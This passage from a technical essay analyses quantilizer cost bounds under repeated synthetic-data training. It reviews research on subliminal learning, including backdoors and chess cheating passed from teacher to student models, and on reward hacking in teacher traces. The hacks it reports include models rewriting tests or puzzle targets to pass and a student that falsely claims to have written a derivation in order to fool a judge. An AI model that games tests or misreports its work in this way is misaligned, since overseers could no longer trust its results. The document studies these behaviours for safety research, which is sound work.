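| 5 | 1,024 | 47.5 | 2.3 |
| Ceiling for any number of rounds | None | None | 2.5 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 multiplies these values by ten. After five all-synthetic rounds, its hidden cost can be 4⁵/0.1 = 10,240 times the human cost. With one-sixth synthetic data, it is at most 2.5/0.1 = 25 times the human cost in any generation. To guarantee a harm rate below 1%, a designer would need the human harm rate to be below about one in a million answers in the all-synthetic case and below one in 2,500 in the mixed case.

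An equal mix of human and synthetic data fails the condition for every K of 2 or more. Ferbach and colleagues used this mix in experiments on simple artificial datasets, and the loop stayed stable in the sense that the model kept its variety. A rare harmful output could still become common in such a loop. With K = 4, an output that starts at one in a million and wins every comparison roughly doubles in frequency each round and eventually settles at about 46% of everything the model produces. The human half of the data only keeps the output from reaching 100%.

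Keeping the ratio low also limits what curation can achieve. Under a ceiling of 2.5, the best outputs become at most 2.5 times as common, which is no more than a quantilizer with q = 0.4 would achieve in one step. A chain never has a better guarantee than quantilizing the human distribution directly. A direct quantilizer with q = 1/10,240 has the same cost bound as the five all-synthetic rounds, and Taylor's optimality result implies that its average proxy score is at least as high. The chain is more practical, however, because nobody can collect ten thousand human answers to every request, whereas a trained student produces formerly rare answers in a few draws.

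Models can also deteriorate in a loop without any curation, which is called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how models that train on their own output lose rare patterns first and then variety in general, because each round trains on a limited sample of the previous round's output. In one theoretical model with no real data, the loop ends with a single output, and each output's chance of being that one equals its original probability, so the expected hidden cost stays the same when averaged over many loops. But a developer has only one loop, and a harm with an original probability of one in 1,000 has that same chance of becoming the model's only behaviour. Xie and Hu recommend using real data in every round, with a synthetic share of 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions and at most 10% for safety-critical uses. These figures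 are meant to prevent collapse and do not ensure a useful cost bound. A synthetic share of 30% meets the condition only up to K = 3, and 10% only up to K = 9.

### When curation lowers the cost

All these factors are worst cases, in which the reward ranks the harmful output first. Curation often makes harmful outputs rarer instead. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful and the reward ranks all of them last, best-of-4 returns a harmful answer only when all four draws are harmful, a chance of one in 100 million. If harm is unrelated to the reward, selection leaves its rate unchanged on average.

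As selection accumulates, an output must score higher to become more common than it was in the original model. After one round of best-of-4, a rare output has become more common only if it scores higher than about 63% of the original answers. After five rounds with the same reward, only outputs in the top 0.7% have become more common, and the rest have become rarer. Repeated curation therefore removes most kinds of harm, including many that nobody looked for, and concentrates what is left among the highest-scoring answers. A designer who wants to know whether the worst case applies should examine those answers, since a random sample of the original model's output would contain very few of them.

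### Letting the base distribution improve on purpose

Some researchers have proposed deliberately raising the base distribution. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes an agent that first learns to imitate people's attempts at a task, together with the rewards they earned. Developers then ask it for behaviour typical of the top 5% of rewards seen so far and add the resulting attempts to its training data. As the attempts improve, the threshold for the top 5% rises. At any moment the agent is a quantilizer with q = 0.05, but its base distribution shifts as new attempts enter the training data.

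The proposer raised this idea in a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, where Jermyn had worried that asking for the world's best biologist might produce a deceptive AI playing the part. The comment suggested always asking for a fairly good biologist and letting the model's idea of "fairly good" improve over time. Jermyn replied that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden jump to inhuman behaviour, but did not find this very comforting, because a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous model. That doubt is supported by the way density ratios multiply across rounds. Each full round can make an output 20 times as common, so three rounds can make it 8,000 times as common, even though q never changes.

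The proposal includes a warning that reward hacking and deception could eventually look normal and highly rewarded to the agent. One suggested remedy is to draw a fixed share of the data, such as 50%, from the original human attempts. Selecting the top 5% corresponds to K = 20, so by the condition above, the agent's own attempts would have to stay below 5% of the data. With half the data from the human attempts, the largest possible density ratio still reaches about 1,056 after three rounds.

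In the comments on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the author and a commenter disagreed about how quickly a newly discovered hack would spread. The author imagined a memory of 10,000 attempts, only one of which had hacked the reward. The top 5% would contain 500 attempts, and an agent that switched to hacking would badly mispredict the other 499, so the author expected a slow change. The commenter thought one example could be enough for a capable model, because it would reveal that much higher rewards exist. An agent aiming for a particular reward, the commenter added, might also find hacking the most reliable way to get it. The author replied that developers calculate the target reward from the stored attempts, so the agent's beliefs about possible rewards do not set it.

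A calculation suggests that hacks could spread gradually at first and still take over within a few rounds. Suppose the agent imitates its memory exactly, each round replaces the whole memory, and hacked attempts always earn the most. If one of the top 500 attempts is a hack, 0.2% of new attempts are hacks, or 20 in the next 10,000. These make up 4% of the new top 500, so the following round contains 400 hacks. Those fill 80% of the next top 500, so 80% of the attempts in the next round are hacks, and all of them are in the round after that. With half the memory reserved for human attempts, the rates are 0.2%, 2%, 20% and 100% over the same number of rounds. If the agent's own attempts made up only 4% of the memory, the rate would shrink by a fifth each round.

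The author hoped that people would notice early hacks and give negative feedback before they became common. In the version without reserved human data, a reviewer who read 100 random attempts would have an 18% chance of seeing a hack when the rate was 0.2%, and a 98% chance when it was 4%. One round later, four-fifths of the attempts would be hacks. The reviewer would have about one round to recognize and correct the behaviour, or less if the commenter was right about how much a model can learn from one example.

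## Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model's hidden cost can be much higher than its training data suggests, even if reviewers or a program have removed every harmful response. Experiments published since 2025 show that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences or habit of cheating from data in which no reader could find either.

### Changes in distilled reasoning models

Ordinary tests reveal some differences between distilled and other models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with matched instruction-tuned models. Its distilled models include one of the Qwen students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces.

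| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity score, instructions to avoid toxic text | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions that encourage bias without naming a group | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Resistance to prompts designed to elicit harm | 80% | 20% |
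| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to make a harmless moral judgement | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private details leaked on direct request | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Private details leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Private details leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The distilled models did better than the instruction-tuned models on all three privacy tests and had almost the same toxicity, but their rate of stereotyping was more than twice as high. If each stereotyped answer under neutral instructions counts as a harm of 1, the bound on expected harm for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 49% with the instruction-tuned models and 105% with the distilled models. The second bound is uninformative because expected harm can't exceed 100% on this scale.

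These figures do not measure how much the students copied from their teachers. Kini and colleagues compared the students with instruction-tuned models, not with their teachers, so a student could score worse because it lacked the instruction-tuned model's safety training, without having inherited anything. Another group of models, fine-tuned on reasoning traces, had a toxicity score of 41.9%. DeepSeek's students were also fine-tuned on reasoning traces, so the method alone can't explain the large difference between the two groups.

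The study also measured how far training had moved some of the 1.5-billion-parameter models from the instruction-tuned model. On the neutral toxicity prompts, the KL divergence was 357 for the distilled model and 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning. Average toxicity was still much lower for distilled models (20.3%) than for models trained by reinforcement learning (31.4%), although these averages cover more models than those two. Kini and colleagues found that larger divergences often went with larger losses of trustworthiness, but they treat divergence as a warning sign, not a cause.

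In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait from training data that contain no examples of it. A reviewer therefore cannot find and delete such examples, as they could with a stereotyped answer.

### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025, and the journal Nature published their study in April 2026, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The basic experiment has five steps:

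1. Researchers instruct a model to love cats. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

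In the strongest case in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the student named the cat 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists. Without this training, the same model names the target animal about 5% of the time on average across four animals in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026).

Numbers are the purest case, but according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, and when its preference comes from fine-tuning instead of an instruction. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour in this way.

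Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that matter more than a favourite animal in *Beyond Owls*. One teacher had learned to count letters. Another had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and answered in French whenever a prompt mentioned a female name. A third cheated in a chess task that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position.

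| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% for a student of an ordinary teacher |
| French after a female name | About 90,000 number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name or no name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 100,000 number lists | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | At most 7.3% for students of ordinary or randomly altered teachers |

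The chess comparison rules out the explanation that training on numbers makes a model cheat by damaging it. Before this training, the model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. When training changed only the attention layers in both teacher and student, letter counting improved further, to 59.8%.

The French and chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which gave them more to learn from than plain text. For the French experiment, Dubiński and colleagues also kept only the half of the lists most typical of the teacher. The backdoor also passed through plain text, but that took 4.5 million lists, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

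A test of the student can also miss the backdoor. Testers who used only prompts without female names would have estimated the rate of French answers at zero, and a cost bound based on that estimate would also have been zero.

### Why a shared origin usually matters

Teachers based on GPT-4.1 did not pass their preference for owls to Qwen students. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer between model families when they trained Nemotron on the Qwen letter-counter's answers. Nemotron counted correctly 9.5% of the time, against 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

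Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Take any set of inputs, related to the trait or not, and let J be the matrix that converts small weight changes into changes in the outputs on those inputs. The teacher's outputs have moved by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference from these outputs, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The component of that step along the teacher's own change is proportional to

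Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative, and is positive if the teacher's outputs on these inputs have changed at all. So if the teacher's change was a small training step towards a trait, the student's step also moves towards the trait, or at worst leaves it where it was.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. The strength of the trait is a, and the answer to an unrelated question is a + b. Training raises the teacher's a to 0.1, so its answer also becomes 0.1. Training a student on only this answer raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05 each, which gives it half of the teacher's trait. In a model from another family, the answer might depend on b and a third weight, so learning it would leave a unchanged.

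*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an experiment in which a teacher network learns to recognize handwritten digits. The teacher also has extra outputs that are not trained. The student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. It still gains some ability to recognize digits.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers one step near the common starting point, while real distillation takes many steps. A teacher that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence from the digit task that the student's later steps can keep moving it towards the trait, but there is no proof that they will do so in a language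 model.

Traits can pass between model families when the data are richer. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher told to favour, for example, the United Kingdom answered ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. A set of rules and a language model that knew the target then removed every answer with even a subtle sign of the preference. Students from other families still picked up the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later studies traced this to faint cues in the wording, which people and models can often detect by reading the data. They also found weak transfer between families through numbers, so using a teacher and student from different families reduces the risk but does not remove it.

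### A direction that carries the trait

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of what the student learns. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a topic or mood. To find the steering vector for cats, the researchers recorded the model's activations with and without an instruction to love cats and took the average difference.

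They then tested whether this direction was responsible for the transfer:

- They removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, but left the instruction in place. Its students acquired almost none of the preference.
- They dropped the instruction and added the direction instead. Students of this teacher did acquire the preference.
- During training, the average change in a student's activations came to point more and more in the teacher's direction. With numbers from an ordinary teacher, the similarity stayed near 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical directions.
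- Undoing the student's change along its learned direction removed more than half of the new behaviour, and adding that direction to an untrained model produced some of it.

On this account, a trait can pass through a filter because the added direction changes what the teacher writes about animals and also, slightly, which numbers it generates. The filter removes the text about animals, but the student can fit the remaining numbers by learning the same direction, which also gives it the preference for cats.

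Steering also helps predict which traits will pass from teacher to student. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned the preferences that steering could produce directly, with a correlation of 0.75. For four of the animals, including raccoons and frogs, steering did not produce the preference and students did not learn it. The numerical side effects of steering differ between models, and directions taken from the model OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. This difference would explain why it matters that teacher and student share an origin.

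A single direction can't account for everything that passes from teacher to student, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, an arbitrary skill that needed 50,000 examples. Its student, trained on lists of words and general answers with all digits removed, explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 27% for the best linear formula and 92% for the teacher. A steering vector trained directly on the task did as well as the student, at 39%. But when the researchers shifted every input by a half, to values the teacher had never trained on, the vector's score fell to 11%, while the student's fell only to 29%.

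The student learned this skill only when it had access to the teacher's token probabilities. A student given only plain text learned to answer in the right format but not to predict the values. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who looks for a single suspicious direction could miss part of a complicated trait.

### Transfer to related traits

In the example with two weights, the student's b also changed, though the teacher's had not. Something similar happens in language models. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much more likely each of the 30 possible answers became in the student. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

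In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and set-up, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait came first about a quarter of the time, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. The gains were concentrated among similar traits, such as neighbouring colours or cities in one region. This pattern recurred in five models and with several kinds of data, including code and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

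A test for the teacher's exact fault could therefore miss a related fault in the student. Zhao and Zhong studied only harmless preferences, so it is unknown whether this happens with harmful behaviour. They also used students that shared their teachers' starting point.

### What a content filter leaves behind

Hu, Koyejo and Potts show that filtered number lists still contain information about the instruction behind them. A model generated the lists under one particular instruction, and in theory no other instruction makes them as probable on average. Someone who knows the instruction can easily measure its effect. Qwen's average prediction loss on the lists was 0.41 with the hidden instruction restored and 0.52 with no instruction. Hu and colleagues use this difference to search for the instruction, which makes detection possible in some cases, although a person reading the numbers sees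 no sign of it.

Filtering out a few examples can't stop a trait from passing to the student if the signal is spread over the whole dataset. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), replacing a teacher's number lists with resampled ones preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in models with 160 million parameters. Rewriting the data doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrased data still passed on traits in many set-ups.

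Selecting training data can instil a trait even when the teacher writes none of it. One method starts with existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, some from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It keeps the pairs for which an instruction to love owls would most increase a model's leaning towards the preferred answer, and a student trained on those pairs comes to favour owls. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used uniformly random numbers and no teacher. They changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which numbers counted in training, although they call the result preliminary.

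These experiments limit what the earlier calculations about curation can guarantee. Selection can increase each example's frequency only by a bounded factor, but a student's favourite animal also appears in its answers to questions that were not in the training data.

The chess experiment did not involve a quantilizer, but its results can be used to infer the consequence for one. The training data are lists of numbers, which harm nobody, so a designer who used their hidden cost as the base cost would get a cost bound of zero for every q. But if each attempt to cheat counts as a harm of 1, the student's expected hidden cost in the chess task is 0.583. The correct bound therefore rules out nothing for any q below about 58%.

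When teacher and student share an origin, a content filter cannot establish the premise that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is small. They always share one when a model writes its own training data, as in Self-Instruct, Constitutional AI and the successive rounds of Llama 3. Alpaca and DeepSeek's Qwen students came from different model families than their teachers, so most of what they inherited probably passed through the readable content of the responses, where a sufficiently careful filter is more likely to catch it.

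### How strong the effect is in ordinary training

Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning occurs. Many experiments with open models train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. The adapter's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows in each weight matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

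Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. One student trained with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% of the time without it. An untrained model did so 8.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on particular settings. This makes a student harder to test, because a trait that disappears under one prompt may come back under another.

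Feng and colleagues corrected the finding about rank. The earlier comparison had used one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained with full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Since they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, these figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical result. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also found transfer without low-rank training when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector instead of an instruction.

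Penalties that hold a student close to its starting point made transfer stronger in these experiments. In the owl experiment with selected answer pairs, raising the KL penalty weight from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the student's preference for owls, which barely appeared at 0.02. Feng and colleagues suggest that a general liking for an animal is a simpler change to the model than memorizing many examples, so a penalty on large changes favours it. More complex traits might behave differently. Developers who use such penalties to keep a model near a trusted one can't assume that the penalties also block inherited traits.

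In most of these studies, researchers deliberately gave a single teacher a trait and then trained a student on that teacher's output. The open models were small, with at most 35 billion parameters, but Cloud and colleagues also found reliable transfer in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Commercial training data mix many sources, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts found that the trait weakens as unrelated data dilute the teacher's lists. Dubiński and colleagues note that commercial datasets are also larger and may overlap in content with the trait, which could strengthen transfer. They did not test the combined effect of these influences.

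Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines traits that nobody implanted. Versions of Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning showed three traits that other models did not: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers found that filtering out fine-tuning examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly. They discuss seven possible reasons, so the failure can't be attributed to subliminal learning alone.

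## Reward hacking carried by teacher traces

A reader can easily spot cheating in a teacher model's worked solution, unlike a teacher's favourite animal hidden in a list of numbers. But cheating still reaches student models when developers select the training data with an automatic test that the cheating passes. Such cheating is also the worst case for a quantilizer, because the proxy utility ranks the harmful outputs highest.

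### A puzzle whose test the model can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the Countdown numbers game, in which the player must reach a target by ordinary arithmetic, using each of a few given numbers exactly once. The language model receives two short program files. One contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the solution, and the other contains the test that checks it. The model must return both files in full, so it can also change the parts it should leave alone. It is told that it earns a reward only if the test passes and the format is right.

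An honest model fills in the slot. A model can also cheat, or hack, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test. In one example, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. One trained model found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to match. Another rewrote the test to accept any answer.

The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the solution solves the original puzzle, and Khalifa and colleagues used it only to measure the results. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a hack.

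Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from the teacher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The model sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, although nobody had told it to. The researchers followed common practice and kept every attempt that passed the returned test, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks.

### What the hacks did to the students

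Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though cheating would have earned them reward.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the o4-mini attempts before the same reinforcement learning. The hacking rate was close to zero after fine-tuning, but in the models that learned to hack, it began to climb within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, ended with a hacking rate of 96.3% when it always chose the most likely next token and 85.0% when it sampled at random. Qwen3-8B also learned to hack heavily. Both models solved fewer puzzles without hacking as their hacking rates rose.

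Reward hacking stayed low in some models, near zero throughout in Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that size, architecture and pretraining data all matter, but they did not test these factors separately.

A control run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows that the hacking came from hacks in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed every hack before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles.

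They also varied the share of hacks in fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 attempts. The hacking rates after reinforcement learning were approximately as follows:

| Student | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45% to 52% |

Hacking also started later when hacks made up 5% of the training data than when they made up a larger share. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on about 190 hacks among 15,599 attempts, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 100 among 2,000. Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning on data that was 95% honest may have reduced its hacking.

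Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also have learned a particular way of cheating from the data. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Cheating on other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

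| Model | Cheating before training | Cheating after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not stated (3% after fine-tuning) | 17% |

The model cheated in a new way. One problem asked for the largest divisor of n smaller than n, and its visible tests used only 3 and 7. The model returned 1 for every input, which is correct for primes and wrong for most other numbers. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were lower, between 10% and 14%.

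The models had therefore learned something broader than how to edit one file. But these tests did not include models trained by reinforcement learning alone, so they do not show how much of the change came from o4-mini's hacks. The hacks in the puzzles were also obvious and took a single response. Results may differ for cheating that a model spreads over a long task or hides in its reasoning.

### Why filtering on the reward keeps the hacks

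The filter on the o4-mini data was the same test that later supplied the reward. Every hack passes that test by definition, so the filter kept all of them. It removed only failures, including honest attempts that got the answer wrong. Honest failures have low proxy scores but no hidden cost, so removing them raises the average hidden cost of the remaining data.

In this dataset, filtering could raise the share of hacks by a factor of at most 1.026, because nearly all attempts passed and only about 400 of 16,000 were discarded. The factor can be much larger on hard puzzles. O4-mini tended to cheat when it was stuck, so the filtered data for a puzzle it never solved would contain only hacks. A student trained on such data could learn that cheating is the normal response to a puzzle it can't solve.

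Similar hacks appear in data for practical software work. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-480B repair faults in real software projects and fine-tuned smaller models on its attempts. The teacher sometimes looked up the correct repair in the project's history, so the researchers hid that history. Some attempts also passed by changing the tests. The researchers removed these and other low-quality passes, about 3% of the passing attempts, though not all of them were hacks. This reduced the data from 14,600 attempts to 14,100, and the student's success rate rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether it would have made any remaining hacks more common.

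Collecting more results from the same test does not help detect reward hacks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the full record of a training run (the requests, the responses, the test results and the model's own probabilities) has the same distribution whether every passing response is correct or some are hacks. Detecting the hacks requires a second source of information, such as the model-based judge in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which examines passing code for signs of cheating.

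### The same selection in a quantilizer

Khalifa and colleagues did not build a quantilizer, so applying their numbers to one is an inference. Suppose the base distribution is a student model that, on a hard puzzle, hacks the test 1.2% of the time, solves the puzzle honestly 5% of the time and fails otherwise. As with the filter for generated games, a quantilizer that samples only from the passing outputs has a q equal to their share of all outputs.

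Here q = 0.062, so the probability of a hack rises to

0.012 / 0.062 ≈ 19%.

If each hack counts as a harm of 1 and all other outputs are harmless, the base distribution's expected hidden cost is 0.012. The cost bound is 1/q times that, which is also 19%. The quantilizer exactly reaches the bound because every harmful output lies inside the fraction it samples from.

The result depends heavily on how often the student can solve the puzzle without hacking. The base distribution's hack rate is 1.2% in every row below.

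| Honest solutions in the base distribution | q | Hacks among the quantilizer's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 51.2% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 19% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 55% |
| 0% | 1.2% | 100% |

The selection hardly matters on an easy puzzle, but every output that passes on an impossible one is a hack. A designer who measured the student's hacking rate mainly on easy puzzles could therefore find a low rate and still have a quantilizer that hacks whenever a puzzle has no solution.

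Selection also does some good, raising honest solutions from 5% to 81% of the choices in the 5% case. The quantilizer multiplies honest solutions and hacks by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5 to 1.2. Sampling only passing outputs is therefore better than plain imitation as long as one hack does less than about 4.2 times as much harm as one honest solution does good. The designer could easily lose this advantage by adding a second criterion to the proxy, such as a small bonus for short answers. If hacks tend to be shorter, they will rank above the honest solutions, and a quantilizer with q = 1.2% will choose only hacks.

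Best-of-16 sampling, which has nearly the same limit on density ratios, would return a hack about 12% of the time in the 5% case. It does better only because all 16 draws fail 36% of the time.

The 1.2% is the share of hacks in the filtered training data, averaged over all puzzles. The students' own rate before reinforcement learning was close to zero, and nobody has published it for hard puzzles alone. The 5% is an assumption. The calculation shows how the bound behaves but does not predict how often any real model would cheat.

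### Why reinforcement learning goes further

The 96.3% in the experiment is also not a measurement of a quantilizer. A fixed q limits how often a quantilizer can hack. If its base distribution hacks 1.2% of the time, the quantilizer can reach 85%, the trained model's rate under random sampling, only if q is 1.4% or less. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of q, and its updates build on one another.

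Training can also change the ratio of hacks to honest solutions. A quantilizer that samples from all passing outputs keeps the base distribution's ratio on each puzzle. So does the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because it boosts equally rewarded responses by the same factor. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved fewer puzzles honestly as it learned to hack, which would not have happened if training had boosted all passing outputs equally.

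Moya and colleagues work out when the hacks' share grows. They assume that training follows the average reward exactly, in very small steps, and that the test accepts every correct response. The reward then depends only on how often responses pass. Let h be the share of hacks among passing responses, and let s(H), s(G) and s(N) be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to raise the log probability of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses most quickly. The share h grows exactly when

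(s(H) − s(G)) · (s(G) − s(N)) + h |s(H) − s(G)|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it increases with h because hacks then earn more of the total reward. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself once it is common enough. This may be why hacking started sooner in the *Countdown-Code* runs with more hacks in the data, though Moya and colleagues did not analyse those runs.

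Their simulations of a simple choice problem follow this pattern. When hacks began as 10% of the passing responses, the rate of correct responses rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The test checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its responses passed the test, but only 2.2% were correct. The mixture contained far more hacks than o4-mini's data, so the experiment shows how far the process can go but can't be used to estimate how often it starts.

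Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to a quantilizer that has been measured. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of proxy reward models trained on the preferences of another reward model, which served as the true reward. As n grew, the true reward often rose and then fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. Errors in the training labels made the decline more pronounced.

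### Cheating by claiming to have done the work

Outside mathematics and programming, developers often have a language model judge which criteria a response meets on a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that teacher-written answers can carry reward hacks in this setting too. They showed a teacher model the rubric for each science question and told it to maximize its score without mentioning the rubric. They fine-tuned a student model on these answers, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores.

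After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the student's responses. In response to one physics question, the student wrote that its answer contained a full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote its evidence, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

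Wang and colleagues compared this with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher rates the student's own responses. When a student was trained this way before the same reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading barely changed its average score, from 0.894 to 0.889. They suggest that the first student picked up claims of compliance from the teacher's answers and that the reward then reinforced them. They did not report how common such claims were in those answers, so this explanation is less certain than the one for the puzzles, where a control run without hacks confirmed the cause.

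### When students exploit a teacher's ratings

On-policy distillation has become common. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models that use it. Students never copy a complete answer from the teacher, which may keep some hacks out. But the teacher's ratings then act as a proxy utility that students can exploit.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a case of this in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was the smaller pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tested both on competition mathematics with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

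| Measure | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Answers that hit the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Answers with severe repetition | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

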